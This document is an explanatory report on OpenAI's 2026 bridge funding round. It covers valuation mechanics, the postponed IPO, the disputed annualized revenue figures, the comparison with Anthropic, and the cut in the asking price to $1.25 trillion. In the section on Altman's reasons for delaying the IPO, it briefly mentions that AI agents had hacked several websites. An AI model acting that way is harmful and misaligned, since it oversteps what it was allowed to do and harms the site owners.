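# OpenAI's cut from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion in its October 2026 fundraising

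## What does a private company's valuation mean, and where did OpenAI's stand before this round?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out in autumn 2026 to raise about $30 billion from private investors. It had put off its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, and presented the new money as bridge funding until the IPO. It first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By 22 October it was negotiating at $1.25 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026), an article in The Next Web that draws on CNBC, Bloomberg and the Financial Times. Those outlets relied on unnamed sources and on documents that the Financial Times had seen. Both figures were proposed valuations, and neither included the money OpenAI hoped to raise.

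A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. On a stock exchange, buyers and sellers set the share price every trading day. A private company's share price is set when it holds a funding round, a sale of new shares to a group of investors on common terms. The company and a few investors agree on the price, and the valuation applies it to every share, including those of founders, employees and earlier investors who took no part in the sale.

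*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) uses the payments company Square as an example. In October 2014, Square raised $150 million by selling 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each. Counting all employee options, including those not yet granted, Square had 388 million shares. Multiplying that total by $15.46 gives a valuation of $6 billion, although the new shares made up only one-fortieth of the total.

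Investors and reporters use two versions of the figure. The pre-money valuation is the agreed worth of the company before the new investment goes in, and the post-money valuation includes that investment:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' stake = new money ÷ post-money valuation

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced the last funding round it would complete before the autumn. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported initial commitments of $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. More investors joined in March, and commitments had reached $122 billion when the round closed on 31 March (OpenAI, 2026). The post-money valuation was therefore $730 billion + $122 billion = $852 billion, and the new shares made up 122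 ÷ 852, or about 14%, of the company. The pre-money valuation stayed the same as the round grew. It is the natural figure to negotiate because it sets the share price regardless of how much the company raises.

OpenAI's valuation had risen steeply to reach $852 billion. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) gives the post-money valuations of the two earlier rounds, and SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the pre-money figure for the second of them. Between the 2025 and 2026 rounds, existing shareholders sold shares to new buyers in a secondary sale, from which OpenAI received no money. The Decoder (2026) reports that this sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion. The stakes and the first pre-money figure in the table are calculated from the formulas.

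| Date | Transaction | Pre-money | New money | Post-money | New investors' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Funding round | $150.4 billion | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | 4% |
| March 2025 | Funding round | $260 billion | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13% |
| October 2025 | Secondary sale | – | none | $500 billion | – |
| March 2026 | Funding round | $730 billion | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14% |

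Reporters use different figures from these columns as "the last valuation", and the choice changes how large a rise looks. Within days, they were comparing the $730 billion price with different earlier figures. IFR (2026), a capital markets magazine, called it almost triple the previous round's figure, comparing pre-money with pre-money. Small (2026), in Entrepreneur, compared it with the $300 billion post-money figure and wrote that the valuation had doubled. Measured from the October secondary sale, the rise was 46%.

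The same thing happened in the autumn. In September, when a $1.5 trillion valuation was being discussed, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, compared it with $730 billion and called it roughly double. His October article used $852 billion. The $1.25 trillion price is 71% above $730 billion and 47% above $852 billion. The 47% figure better reflects the change in the share price, because a new pre-money valuation includes the shares sold in March. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, evidently uses the same base. In November she put the new valuation at almost one and a half times that of the March round, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). The 47% figure is still approximate, because the exact rise in the share price depends on how many shares OpenAI has issued since March and on whether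 its count includes shares that investors have promised to buy but not yet paid for.

### Why the headline figure is not a market value

A listed company's market capitalization is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and many traders help set that price. A private company's valuation rests on a price that very few buyers have agreed to pay. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank accounted for $110 billion of the $122 billion in OpenAI's March round, or 90%, and Amazon and Nvidia also sell to OpenAI. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, records a contract for cloud computing services alongside the share purchase. According to IFR, Nvidia's investment came with a commitment from OpenAI to buy more of its chips. An investor who also gains a large customer may accept a higher price than one who gets only the shares. However, the investors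 who provided the remaining $12 billion bought at the same valuation. They were largely fund managers and other financial investors, along with individuals who invested more than $3 billion through their banks.

A private company's shares also trade rarely. Its valuation stays the same between sales, whatever happens to the business, and doesn't reflect the views of investors who stay away because they think it is too high.

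The terms of the shares are a less obvious problem. Investors in a private company usually buy preferred shares, which have protections that founders' and employees' common shares lack. The standard protection is a liquidation preference, which means that if the company is sold or wound up, the investors are owed a set sum before common shareholders receive anything. A "1x" preference returns the original investment. Some investors also get seniority, which means they are paid before earlier investors, or an IPO ratchet, which gives them extra shares if the company lists at a low price.

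Suppose an investor puts in I at a post-money valuation of P, and the company later sells for X. With a plain 1x preference, the investor receives the larger of two amounts, either a share of the sale price, (I ÷ P) × X, or the original investment, up to X. Someone who invested $100 million at a $1 billion valuation owns a tenth of the company. If it sells for $500 million, a 10% stake in common shares would bring in at most $50 million, while the preferred shares return the full $100 million. A preferred share is therefore worth more than a common share, and multiplying its price by the total number of shares overstates the company's value.

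Gornall and Strebulaev, two finance professors, measured how much post-money valuations overstate companies' value. They studied 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and had lawyers and law students extract the terms of each share class from the companies' certificates of incorporation, the legal charters that define shareholders' rights. Their model assumes the newest investors paid a fair price for their shares. It simulates the range of prices at which the company might eventually list or sell, then finds the total company value at which the newest shares are worth what those investors paid. In the standard case, the model's estimate for a company that raises $100 million at $1 billion post-money on ordinary terms is $771 million.

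Gornall and Strebulaev published the final version in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2020. Post-money valuations averaged 48% above the model's fair value, and 14 of the companies were more than 100% above it. Common shares were overvalued by 56% when priced the same as the newest shares. After adjusting for the terms, they found that 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

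The estimates depend on assumptions, such as how often companies list rather than sell themselves. The median overvaluation in the 2017 version was 37%. It fell to 23% if common shareholders always got the kind of exit that suited them best, an assumption the professors called unrealistic. Square's later listing supports the general finding. The model put the company's fair value at $2.2 billion, compared with a headline valuation of $6 billion. Thirteen months later Square went public at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the new money, and the investors who had paid $15.46 a share collected $93 million in extra shares under their ratchet.

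The model assumes that the newest investors paid the right price for their own shares, so "overvalued" here does not cover a price that was too high because those investors were too hopeful. The companies in the sample were also much smaller than OpenAI, with an average post-money valuation of $3.3 billion.

How far the finding applies to OpenAI depends on the company's share terms, which are only partly public. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that after the company's reorganization in October 2025 all equity holders owned "the same type of traditional stock". The investors of March 2026 bought preferred shares, which Amazon's filing names as Series C Preferred Stock. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) says that SoftBank's preferred shares convert automatically into common shares on an IPO. SoftBank Group had also disclosed a 1x liquidation preference for the 2025 round.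 Neither Amazon's nor SoftBank's announcement of its 2026 purchase mentions the size of any liquidation preference, the rank of the new shares against older ones, or a ratchet, and Amazon redacted parts of the agreement it filed. A memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI quotes clauses from the company's certificate of incorporation, but these concern control, such as who may vote for directors.

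The missing terms could matter a great deal. A plain 1x preference probably adds little to the valuation of a company as large as OpenAI, because such a company is far more likely to list than to sell itself, and its preferred shares become common shares when it lists. Gornall and Strebulaev calculated in 2017 that Uber, whose newest investors had few special rights, was overvalued by only 12%. When they added a hypothetical right for those investors to block a listing below their purchase price, the overvaluation rose to 52% and Uber's fair value fell from about $61 billion to $45 billion.

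### How investors and a company arrive at a price

A funding round passes through several stages, and the valuation in a news report may come from any of them. The company first shows its results and plans to prospective investors and names an asking price, the valuation it would like. It then looks for a lead investor, who negotiates the terms on which others invest and usually puts in a large share of the money. Large rounds can have several lead investors. SoftBank led OpenAI's March round together with the venture firm a16z, D. E. Shaw Ventures, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, the private equity firm TPG and accounts that T. Rowe Price advises. Once the leads accept a price, other investors say how much they will put in. Investors then sign binding commitments, usually with conditions, and pay either at once or in parts known as tranches.

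SoftBank Group's board approved its investment in the March round on 20 February 2026, and the company signed on 27 February. It scheduled three payments of $10 billion each, for 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. SoftBank made the second payment on 1 July as planned, as its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) confirms, with money it had borrowed for the purpose.

Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion on 31 March. It owes the other $35 billion only if OpenAI reaches certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States, and the obligation lapses at the end of 2028. According to GeekWire, a confidential IPO filing can trigger the purchase, but Amazon does not have to pay until at least five business days after the public filing. Amazon may therefore pay later if OpenAI delays its listing.

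Amazon and SoftBank together promised $80 billion, but only $25 billion of it was due by 1 April. The headline valuation of $852 billion includes the full $80 billion. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, the same share price gives a post-money valuation of $817 billion, and the new investors' stake falls from 14% to just under 11%.

The $1.4 trillion figure was an asking price, from the first of these stages, so lowering it only changed a proposal. In a down round, a company completes a sale of new shares at a lower price than in the previous round, and the previous round's investors then hold shares that sell for less than they paid.

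A funding round is a down round if its pre-money valuation is lower than the previous round's post-money valuation. If OpenAI were to raise $100 billion at $800 billion pre-money, its post-money valuation would reach a record $900 billion, but each share would cost 6% less than in March, assuming the number of shares was otherwise unchanged. The cut to $1.25 trillion reduced the proposed increase over March from 64% to 47%, which still left the autumn round far from a down round.

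Investors can bargain over terms as well as price, so a higher share price does not always mean they think a company is worth more. In August 2008, during the financial crisis and after a third failed rocket launch, SpaceX sold new shares at $3.88, up from $3.00 the year before. SpaceX had promised the buyers twice their money back, ahead of every other shareholder, if someone bought the company. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the value of SpaceX had fallen by 67%.

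## Where did the $1.4 trillion figure come from?

Bloomberg published OpenAI's $1.4 trillion asking price on 29 September 2026, two weeks after the first reports that the company might raise more private money. By then, the press had also reported that investors had proposed about $1.2 trillion and that OpenAI thought it should get at least $1.5 trillion. All three figures came from unnamed people, and none of the reports explains how OpenAI arrived at $1.4 trillion.

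### The IPO that OpenAI put off

Until September, the price under discussion was for an IPO. On 8 June, OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a draft before investors see it, and it doesn't oblige the company to list. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it expected the news to leak, had not decided when to list, and had some plans that were "likely easier as a private company".

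By then OpenAI had already hired banks and lawyers to go public as early as September, with a working target valuation of $1 trillion, according to PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private markets. On 25 June The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 instead. According to Quartz (2026), advisers told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he could wait until 2027 and list at $1 trillion, or list sooner at a lower valuation. Altman told them that any reduction was a nonstarter. According to The Decoder, the valuation he wanted appeared to be the main reason for the delay.

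The advisers were also worried about the stock market, and about SpaceX in particular. Elon Musk's rocket and AI company had just raised $85 billion in its own IPO (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). According to PitchBook, SpaceX sold its shares at $135, and they reached $225.64 within three trading days. By 23 June they had fallen to $147.11, about 35% below the peak but still above the IPO price. SoftBank had counted on a quick payoff from OpenAI's listing, and its shares fell 13% in a day on the news that OpenAI might wait.

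Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told staff on 19 August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with her remarks. She added that it could list in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Friar described the IPO as "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility on timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner* (2026) took this to mean that the company did not need the cash from an IPO, but six weeks later OpenAI was seeking $30 billion.

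Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO on Friday 11 September, in an interview that the business magazine Fortune published the next day. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, calls this the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026. Friar had left open the possibility of a 2026 listing, and her remarks had reached the press only through unnamed sources. Altman said "I would say not 2026" but did not promise a 2027 listing. Shontell (2026), the magazine's editor-in-chief, who interviewed him, wrote in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that the IPO "won't take place until 2027", while Estrada wrote "2027 or later".

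### Altman's reasons for waiting

The interview came at the end of a bad week for the AI industry. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from its rival Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. AI agents had also hacked several websites in the preceding months. Altman told Fortune that he was happy to delay the IPO to do what safety required. He said that OpenAI had discussed pausing as its models reached new levels of capability, and that he wanted it to be free to make decisions that did not obviously serve its business or its shareholders. He told Shontell he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development.

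Altman repeated the argument on Bloomberg TV on 29 September. He said OpenAI was adjusting to a new level of AI capability and wanted to make some decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company". He expected investors to be patient. That week OpenAI also announced that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not meet its internal safety standards, according to *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Withholding a finished product could quickly lower a newly public company's share price.

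Some reporters looked for other reasons. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether apocalyptic fears about the future were easier to discuss than present concerns. She also pointed out that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and now had to wait longer for a chance to sell. In *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*, Rao (2026) saw the private round as a sign that the IPO market was stalling.

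Safety can explain why Altman ruled out 2026 when he did, but it explains much less about why OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 in June, when the reported obstacles were the $1 trillion price and nervous investors. By mid-September the price was probably less of an obstacle, since investors were offering more than $1 trillion privately, but that offer doesn't show what stock market investors would have paid. Ma describes markets as still choppy in September, with the war in Iran pushing up oil prices and inflation forecasts.

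### Three prices in two weeks

The Financial Times broke the story on 15 September, three days after Fortune published the interview. It reported that OpenAI was in early talks with large investors about a private round at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. According to Dina's summary of the coverage, the investors had started the talks, and the figure could still change in the coming months. Bloomberg reported the talks the same day. The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* put the possible valuation at "$1.2 trillion or more", so even the investors' figure may have been a starting point.

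The next day The New York Times reported that investors had proposed $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI believed it should get at least $1.5 trillion. OpenAI cited growing demand for its coding tool, Codex, and its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The newspaper's sources stressed that OpenAI had made no decisions.

On 29 September Bloomberg reported that OpenAI aimed to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, "not including the money raised". The discussions were still early, and OpenAI declined to comment.

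| Date of report | Outlet | Valuation | Whose figure | Pre-money or post-money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Financial Times, Bloomberg | about $1.2 trillion | Investors' proposal | Not given |
| 16 September | The New York Times | at least $1.5 trillion | OpenAI's view | Not given |
| 29 September | Bloomberg | about $1.4 trillion | OpenAI's asking price | Pre-money |

Only the last figure is clearly labelled as including or excluding the new money. Dina does not say which applies to the $1.2 trillion and $1.5 trillion figures, and neither did Bloomberg when it mentioned the $1.2 trillion again on 29 September. Dina compares the $1.5 trillion with March's pre-money figure, but this is only weak evidence that it was pre-money too, since reporters often mix pre-money and post-money figures.

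If the round was to be about $30 billion, it makes little difference that the two earlier figures weren't labeled pre-money or post-money. If both were post-money, subtracting $30 billion gives pre-money valuations of $1.17 trillion and $1.47 trillion, and $1.4 trillion still lies between them. OpenAI's $1.5 trillion figure would match the $1.4 trillion it later asked for only if it had included $100 billion of new money, more than three times the amount Bloomberg reported.

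According to the reported figures, the $1.4 trillion asking price was $200 billion more than the investors had offered and $100 billion less than OpenAI thought it should get. It may have been a compromise, or OpenAI may have sounded out investors and found that they would not pay $1.5 trillion. Bloomberg mentioned that $1.4 trillion could put OpenAI back above Anthropic's most recent private valuation, but did not give this as the reason for the price.

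The New York Times reported that OpenAI believed it was worth $1.5 trillion, but the reports don't show that OpenAI ever sought investment at that valuation. The drop to $1.4 trillion was therefore not a price cut in the same sense as the later drop to $1.25 trillion.

One person also told Bloomberg that investors were driving the round because OpenAI's revenue was growing strongly. This fits the Financial Times' account that investors made the first approach. However, a company selling shares benefits when people think that buyers came to it, and Bloomberg did not say which side its source was on. The investors also made their approach at $1.2 trillion, which is no evidence that they would invest at $1.4 trillion.

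The price mattered more to the new investors than to OpenAI's existing shareholders, at least in terms of who would own what. Using the formulas for post-money valuation and investors' stake, a $30 billion round works out as follows:

| Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | New investors' stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | $1.23 trillion | 2.4% |
| $1.4 trillion | $1.43 trillion | 2.1% |
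| $1.5 trillion | $1.53 trillion | 2.0% |

At the investors' price, existing shareholders would have given up only about half a percentage point more of the company than at OpenAI's price, while new investors would have received 25% more shares for the same money. OpenAI also had reason to want a high price because stock market investors could compare the IPO price with the price in the private round. If OpenAI later listed below $1.4 trillion, the investors in the bridge round would have paid more than the public.

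### What the bridge was for

Postponing its IPO left OpenAI without the money the listing would have raised. Bloomberg's sources described the new round as a bridge that would provide additional capital in place of an IPO. Two weeks earlier, one person had told Bloomberg that the money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters and pay for acquisitions. OpenAI had already spent billions of dollars on startups, including the designer Jony Ive's device company. Another person told Bloomberg that any decision on the round would depend on when OpenAI went public.

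$30 billion would roughly cover a delay of one or two quarters. OpenAI's operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 was $12.3 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by The Next Web. At that rate, $30 billion would last a little under two and a half quarters. This estimate is crude because an operating loss can include costs that aren't paid in cash, such as shares for employees, and leaves out spending on long-lived equipment.

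The postponement could also delay Amazon's conditional $35 billion from the March round. None of the September reports links that payment to the bridge round, but the two amounts are similar.

This makes Friar's August remarks easier to reconcile with the new round. The March money may well have let OpenAI choose when to list, as she told staff. But OpenAI used some of it each quarter it waited, and a private round would let it keep waiting while drawing down its reserves more slowly.

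### Dating the asking price

The press had reported the $1.4 trillion valuation by the end of September, although some later reports say that OpenAI pitched it to investors in early October. The Straits Times published Bloomberg's story at 9:09 a.m. on 30 September in Singapore, which was the evening of 29 September in New York. Rao wrote about it a few hours later and linked to a Bloomberg article dated 29 September.

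Both dates can be right. Bloomberg described the valuation OpenAI was seeking and called the discussions early, so OpenAI may have settled on a price in late September and formally pitched it to a wider group of investors in the following days. The asking price dates from 29 September at the latest, and OpenAI reportedly took it to investors in early October.

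## What did OpenAI show investors to justify the price?

OpenAI justified the price mainly by pointing to its fast revenue growth. In October it told investors that its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $50 billion and would hit $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*, which summarizes a Reuters report of 19 October. Three weeks earlier, on the day the $1.4 trillion asking price became public, Axios had reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was already close to $70 billion.

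Annualized revenue is an informal measure that companies calculate in different ways. Many multiply one month's revenue by 12, according to a Reuters story on KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. OpenAI combines what it earns from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

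### How $70 billion became $50 billion

| Date of report | Outlet | Annualized revenue | Date the figure applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Bloomberg, The Information | above $40 billion | Mid-August |
| 29 September | Axios | almost $70 billion | September |
| 8 October | Financial Times | almost $50 billion | End of September |
| 9 October | Bloomberg | $70 billion or more | End of 2026 (forecast) |
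| 19 October | Reuters | $50 billion | October |
| 3 December | The Wall Street Journal | about $50 billion | End of November |

On 29 September, Bloomberg repeated its August figure of more than $40 billion in annualized revenue and, citing one person, added that this revenue had grown by 70% since July, according to The Straits Times. The same day, *Scoop*, an Axios article (Mills, 2026), reported that annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion. Two days later, The Next Web repeated the Axios total in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026).

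Then the Financial Times reported that the September figure was almost $50 billion. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) collects several partly conflicting explanations for the $20 billion gap. The Financial Times wrote that OpenAI's investors had produced the higher number while trying to compare the company directly with Anthropic, which counts some sales differently. Axios gave a similar account of its own scoop, citing sources who described an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The Information traced the number to a single unnamed investor, who estimated it after Friar said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

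The outlets also disagree about whether the $70 billion figure came from OpenAI. A source told CNN that it did not, but Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. The Information reported that OpenAI did not dispute the earlier figures.

The investor may have reached "almost $70 billion" by applying Friar's 70% growth rate to the August figure of $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. None of the reports confirms this. It would have been a mistake, because Friar measured growth from the end of June, and the mid-August run rate already included about six weeks of that growth. At 70% growth, a September figure of $50 billion implies about $29 billion at the end of June.

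OpenAI's actual revenue fits the lower figure. It took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, an annual rate of $27 billion, close to a $29 billion run rate at the quarter's end. A steady climb in annualized revenue from $29 billion to $50 billion over the third quarter would have brought in about $9.9 billion, and OpenAI later reported $10 billion. A climb from $41 billion to $70 billion, which Axios' September numbers imply, would have brought in almost $14 billion.

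That calculation doesn't rule out grossing up, which would have raised both the June and September figures, but $20 billion is a lot to add. According to Reuters' analysis, Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of the revenue it earns through them. If OpenAI had sold everything through partners on those terms, grossing up would raise its $50 billion to only about $60 billion. To reach $70 billion, OpenAI's partners would have to keep a much larger share, or the investors would have to count sales from which OpenAI received nothing.

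Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to customers of its Azure cloud service, and OpenAI received part of that revenue until around April, when the two companies changed their agreement. A person with knowledge of the August figure of $40 billion told The Information that it still included this revenue. An estimate that started from the August figure would therefore have included some partner revenue and counted part of the summer's growth twice. This could reconcile the two explanations, but the reports don't explain how the estimate was calculated.

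### What drove the growth, and what happened to the forecast

OpenAI told investors that growth had picked up after it released GPT-6 Astra, according to Free Press Journal. It also said that price cuts on its cheaper models had increased usage, and indicated that it might cut those prices further. In September, OpenAI had pointed to Codex, but none of the reports gives Codex's revenue.

Most of the revenue growth seems to have come from business customers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in early November that enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of the total. If it doubled to about $25 billion of the $50 billion total, it accounted for $12.5 billion of the roughly $21 billion increase since June, or about 60%. OpenAI also added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025, according to Mills.

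Advertising revenue was still small. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February and reported in August that they were bringing in $1 billion a year. By early December the figure was $3 billion, according to 박 (2026) in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean article based on The Wall Street Journal's reporting.

OpenAI's forecast of $70 billion in annualized revenue by year-end required 40% growth in three months, down from 70% in the previous quarter. OpenAI expected most of that growth to come from its enterprise business. At the end of November, annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, roughly 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations. That implies OpenAI had expected around $62 billion, about where steady growth towards $70 billion would have put it by then. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception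 of a newer model, GPT-6.2. Neither individuals nor businesses had raised their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped.

OpenAI's own fourth-quarter forecast also suggested slower growth. The company expected almost $13 billion in revenue, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. A flat run rate of $50 billion would produce $12.5 billion in a quarter, while steady growth from $50 billion to $70 billion would produce about $15 billion.

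News of the slowdown broke six weeks after the first reports of the $1.25 trillion price, so it can't have caused the cut. In October, investors had to judge the forecast on one very good quarter.

### The price as a multiple of revenue

Investors often compare fast-growing companies by their revenue multiple, the valuation divided by annualized revenue. The table also includes multiples of quarterly and full-year revenue. The full-year forecasts of $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027 come from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

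| Revenue figure | Amount | Multiple at $1.4 trillion | Multiple at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-year revenue, 2026 (forecast) | $35 billion | 40 | 36 |
| Third-quarter revenue × 4 | $40 billion | 35 | 31 |
| Annualized revenue, end of September | $50 billion | 28 | 25 |
| Annualized revenue, end of 2026 (forecast) | $70 billion | 20 | 18 |
| Full-year revenue, 2027 (forecast) | $105 billion | 13 | 12 |

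The choice of revenue figure affects the multiple more than the price cut does. The cut lowers every multiple by 11%, while using $70 billion in revenue instead of $50 billion lowers it by 29%. An investor who believed at the end of September that OpenAI already had $70 billion in annualized revenue would have seen an asking price of 20 times revenue. Nine days later, the same price was 28 times revenue, based on the $50 billion figure. The cut to $1.25 trillion brought the multiple down only to 25, and getting back to 20 would have taken a valuation of $1 trillion.

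OpenAI could still present $70 billion to investors in October, but only as a forecast. An investor who accepted a multiple of 20 on that forecast was paying for growth that had not yet happened.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that the new price was no more generous than its March valuation of $852 billion. Even the original asking price of $1.4 trillion was only 64% above that valuation, while quarterly revenue had grown by about 76% since the first quarter. Second-quarter revenue was up 18% on the first quarter, so first-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion, or $23 billion a year. The March valuation was about 37 times that annual figure, compared with 35 times annualized third-quarter revenue at $1.4 trillion and 31 times at $1.25 trillion. However, investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company grows, because a large company has less room to keep growing at the same rate.

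### Why Anthropic's revenue is not directly comparable

Anthropic, the obvious company to compare with OpenAI, had more revenue. Its quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter, at $11.5 billion against $6.7 billion. Its annualized revenue was above $65 billion in July, and Reuters' sources expected it to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. In the third quarter Anthropic took in $16.96 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Both companies' revenue grew by almost 50% that quarter, though Anthropic's growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before.

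Part of the gap comes from how the companies count sales made through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $16. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the $16 as an expense. Under OpenAI's method, a company records only the $84 it keeps. Anthropic's method therefore shows higher revenue and a lower revenue multiple for the same sale. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Mills writes that both methods comply with US accounting rules, but OpenAI has accused Anthropic of overstating its revenue.

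Different accounting methods explain only a small part of the revenue gap. Half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from sales through cloud partners, which kept about 16% of that money, so excluding their share would lower its total revenue by about 8%. If the proportions were the same in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue by OpenAI's method would have been about $15.6 billion, still 56% more than OpenAI's.

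Anthropic's valuation was also lower relative to its revenue than OpenAI's. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, about 21 times its annualized second-quarter revenue, or 23 times after subtracting its partners' share. The May valuation was 15 times July's run rate of $65 billion, but those figures are two months apart. OpenAI's asking price of $1.4 trillion was 35 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and the reduced price of $1.25 trillion was 31 times.

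A buyer might accept a higher multiple for OpenAI if they expected it to grow faster or earn larger profits later. Both companies grew at about the same rate in the third quarter, and OpenAI was much further from making a profit.

### Losses, cash and computing costs

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, which leaves out the cost of paying employees in shares, rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Revenue grew faster, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. OpenAI gave investors the third-quarter results on 10 November, after the price had come down.

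Other reports put the third-quarter loss at $13.5 billion. The difference is $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Journal. Anthropic's operating loss for the same quarter was $567 million.

OpenAI's cash burn, or how much more it spends than the cash its business brings in, was $8 billion in 2025. In February the company forecast $25 billion for 2026. By December it expected $45 billion, followed by $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It had burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the new forecast implied that it would burn more than $41 billion in the remaining nine months.

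Investors had seen longer-range projections before the October talks. In September the Financial Times reported on a July presentation in which OpenAI expected revenue to grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. It expected to burn $278 billion over those five years, according to 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*. That was less than the $305 billion it had forecast in May, so OpenAI could show investors that its outlook was improving. The December figures were worse, at least for 2026.

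Most of the money goes on compute, the chips and data centers that OpenAI needs to train and run its models. In February OpenAI told investors it was targeting about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. The July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The Journal has since reported that OpenAI's compute commitments to the end of the decade total about $750 billion. These figures may cover different things, because a company can plan to spend more than it has promised to suppliers. Anthropic's IPO prospectus lists obligations of $518 billion for future cloud, computing and infrastructure costs.

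OpenAI's July projections added up to about $840 billion in revenue from 2026 to 2030, slightly less than the $856 billion it expected to spend on compute alone. The plan therefore depended on outside money even if revenue grew almost tenfold.

OpenAI was in no immediate danger of running out of cash. It had more than $130 billion at the end of September, according to 박. If it burned $15 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, it would still have about $75 billion at the end of 2027 without the new round. If the July total of $278 billion in cash burn still holds, about $193 billion of it falls between 2028 and 2030, more than six times what OpenAI was trying to raise in October.

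## How and when was the price lowered to $1.25 trillion?

OpenAI lowered its asking price during the first three weeks of October 2026. It pitched $1.4 trillion to investors early in the month, and on 22 October CNBC and Bloomberg reported that it was negotiating at $1.25 trillion. The reports don't specify which day the price changed, who proposed the new figure, or what OpenAI received for accepting it.

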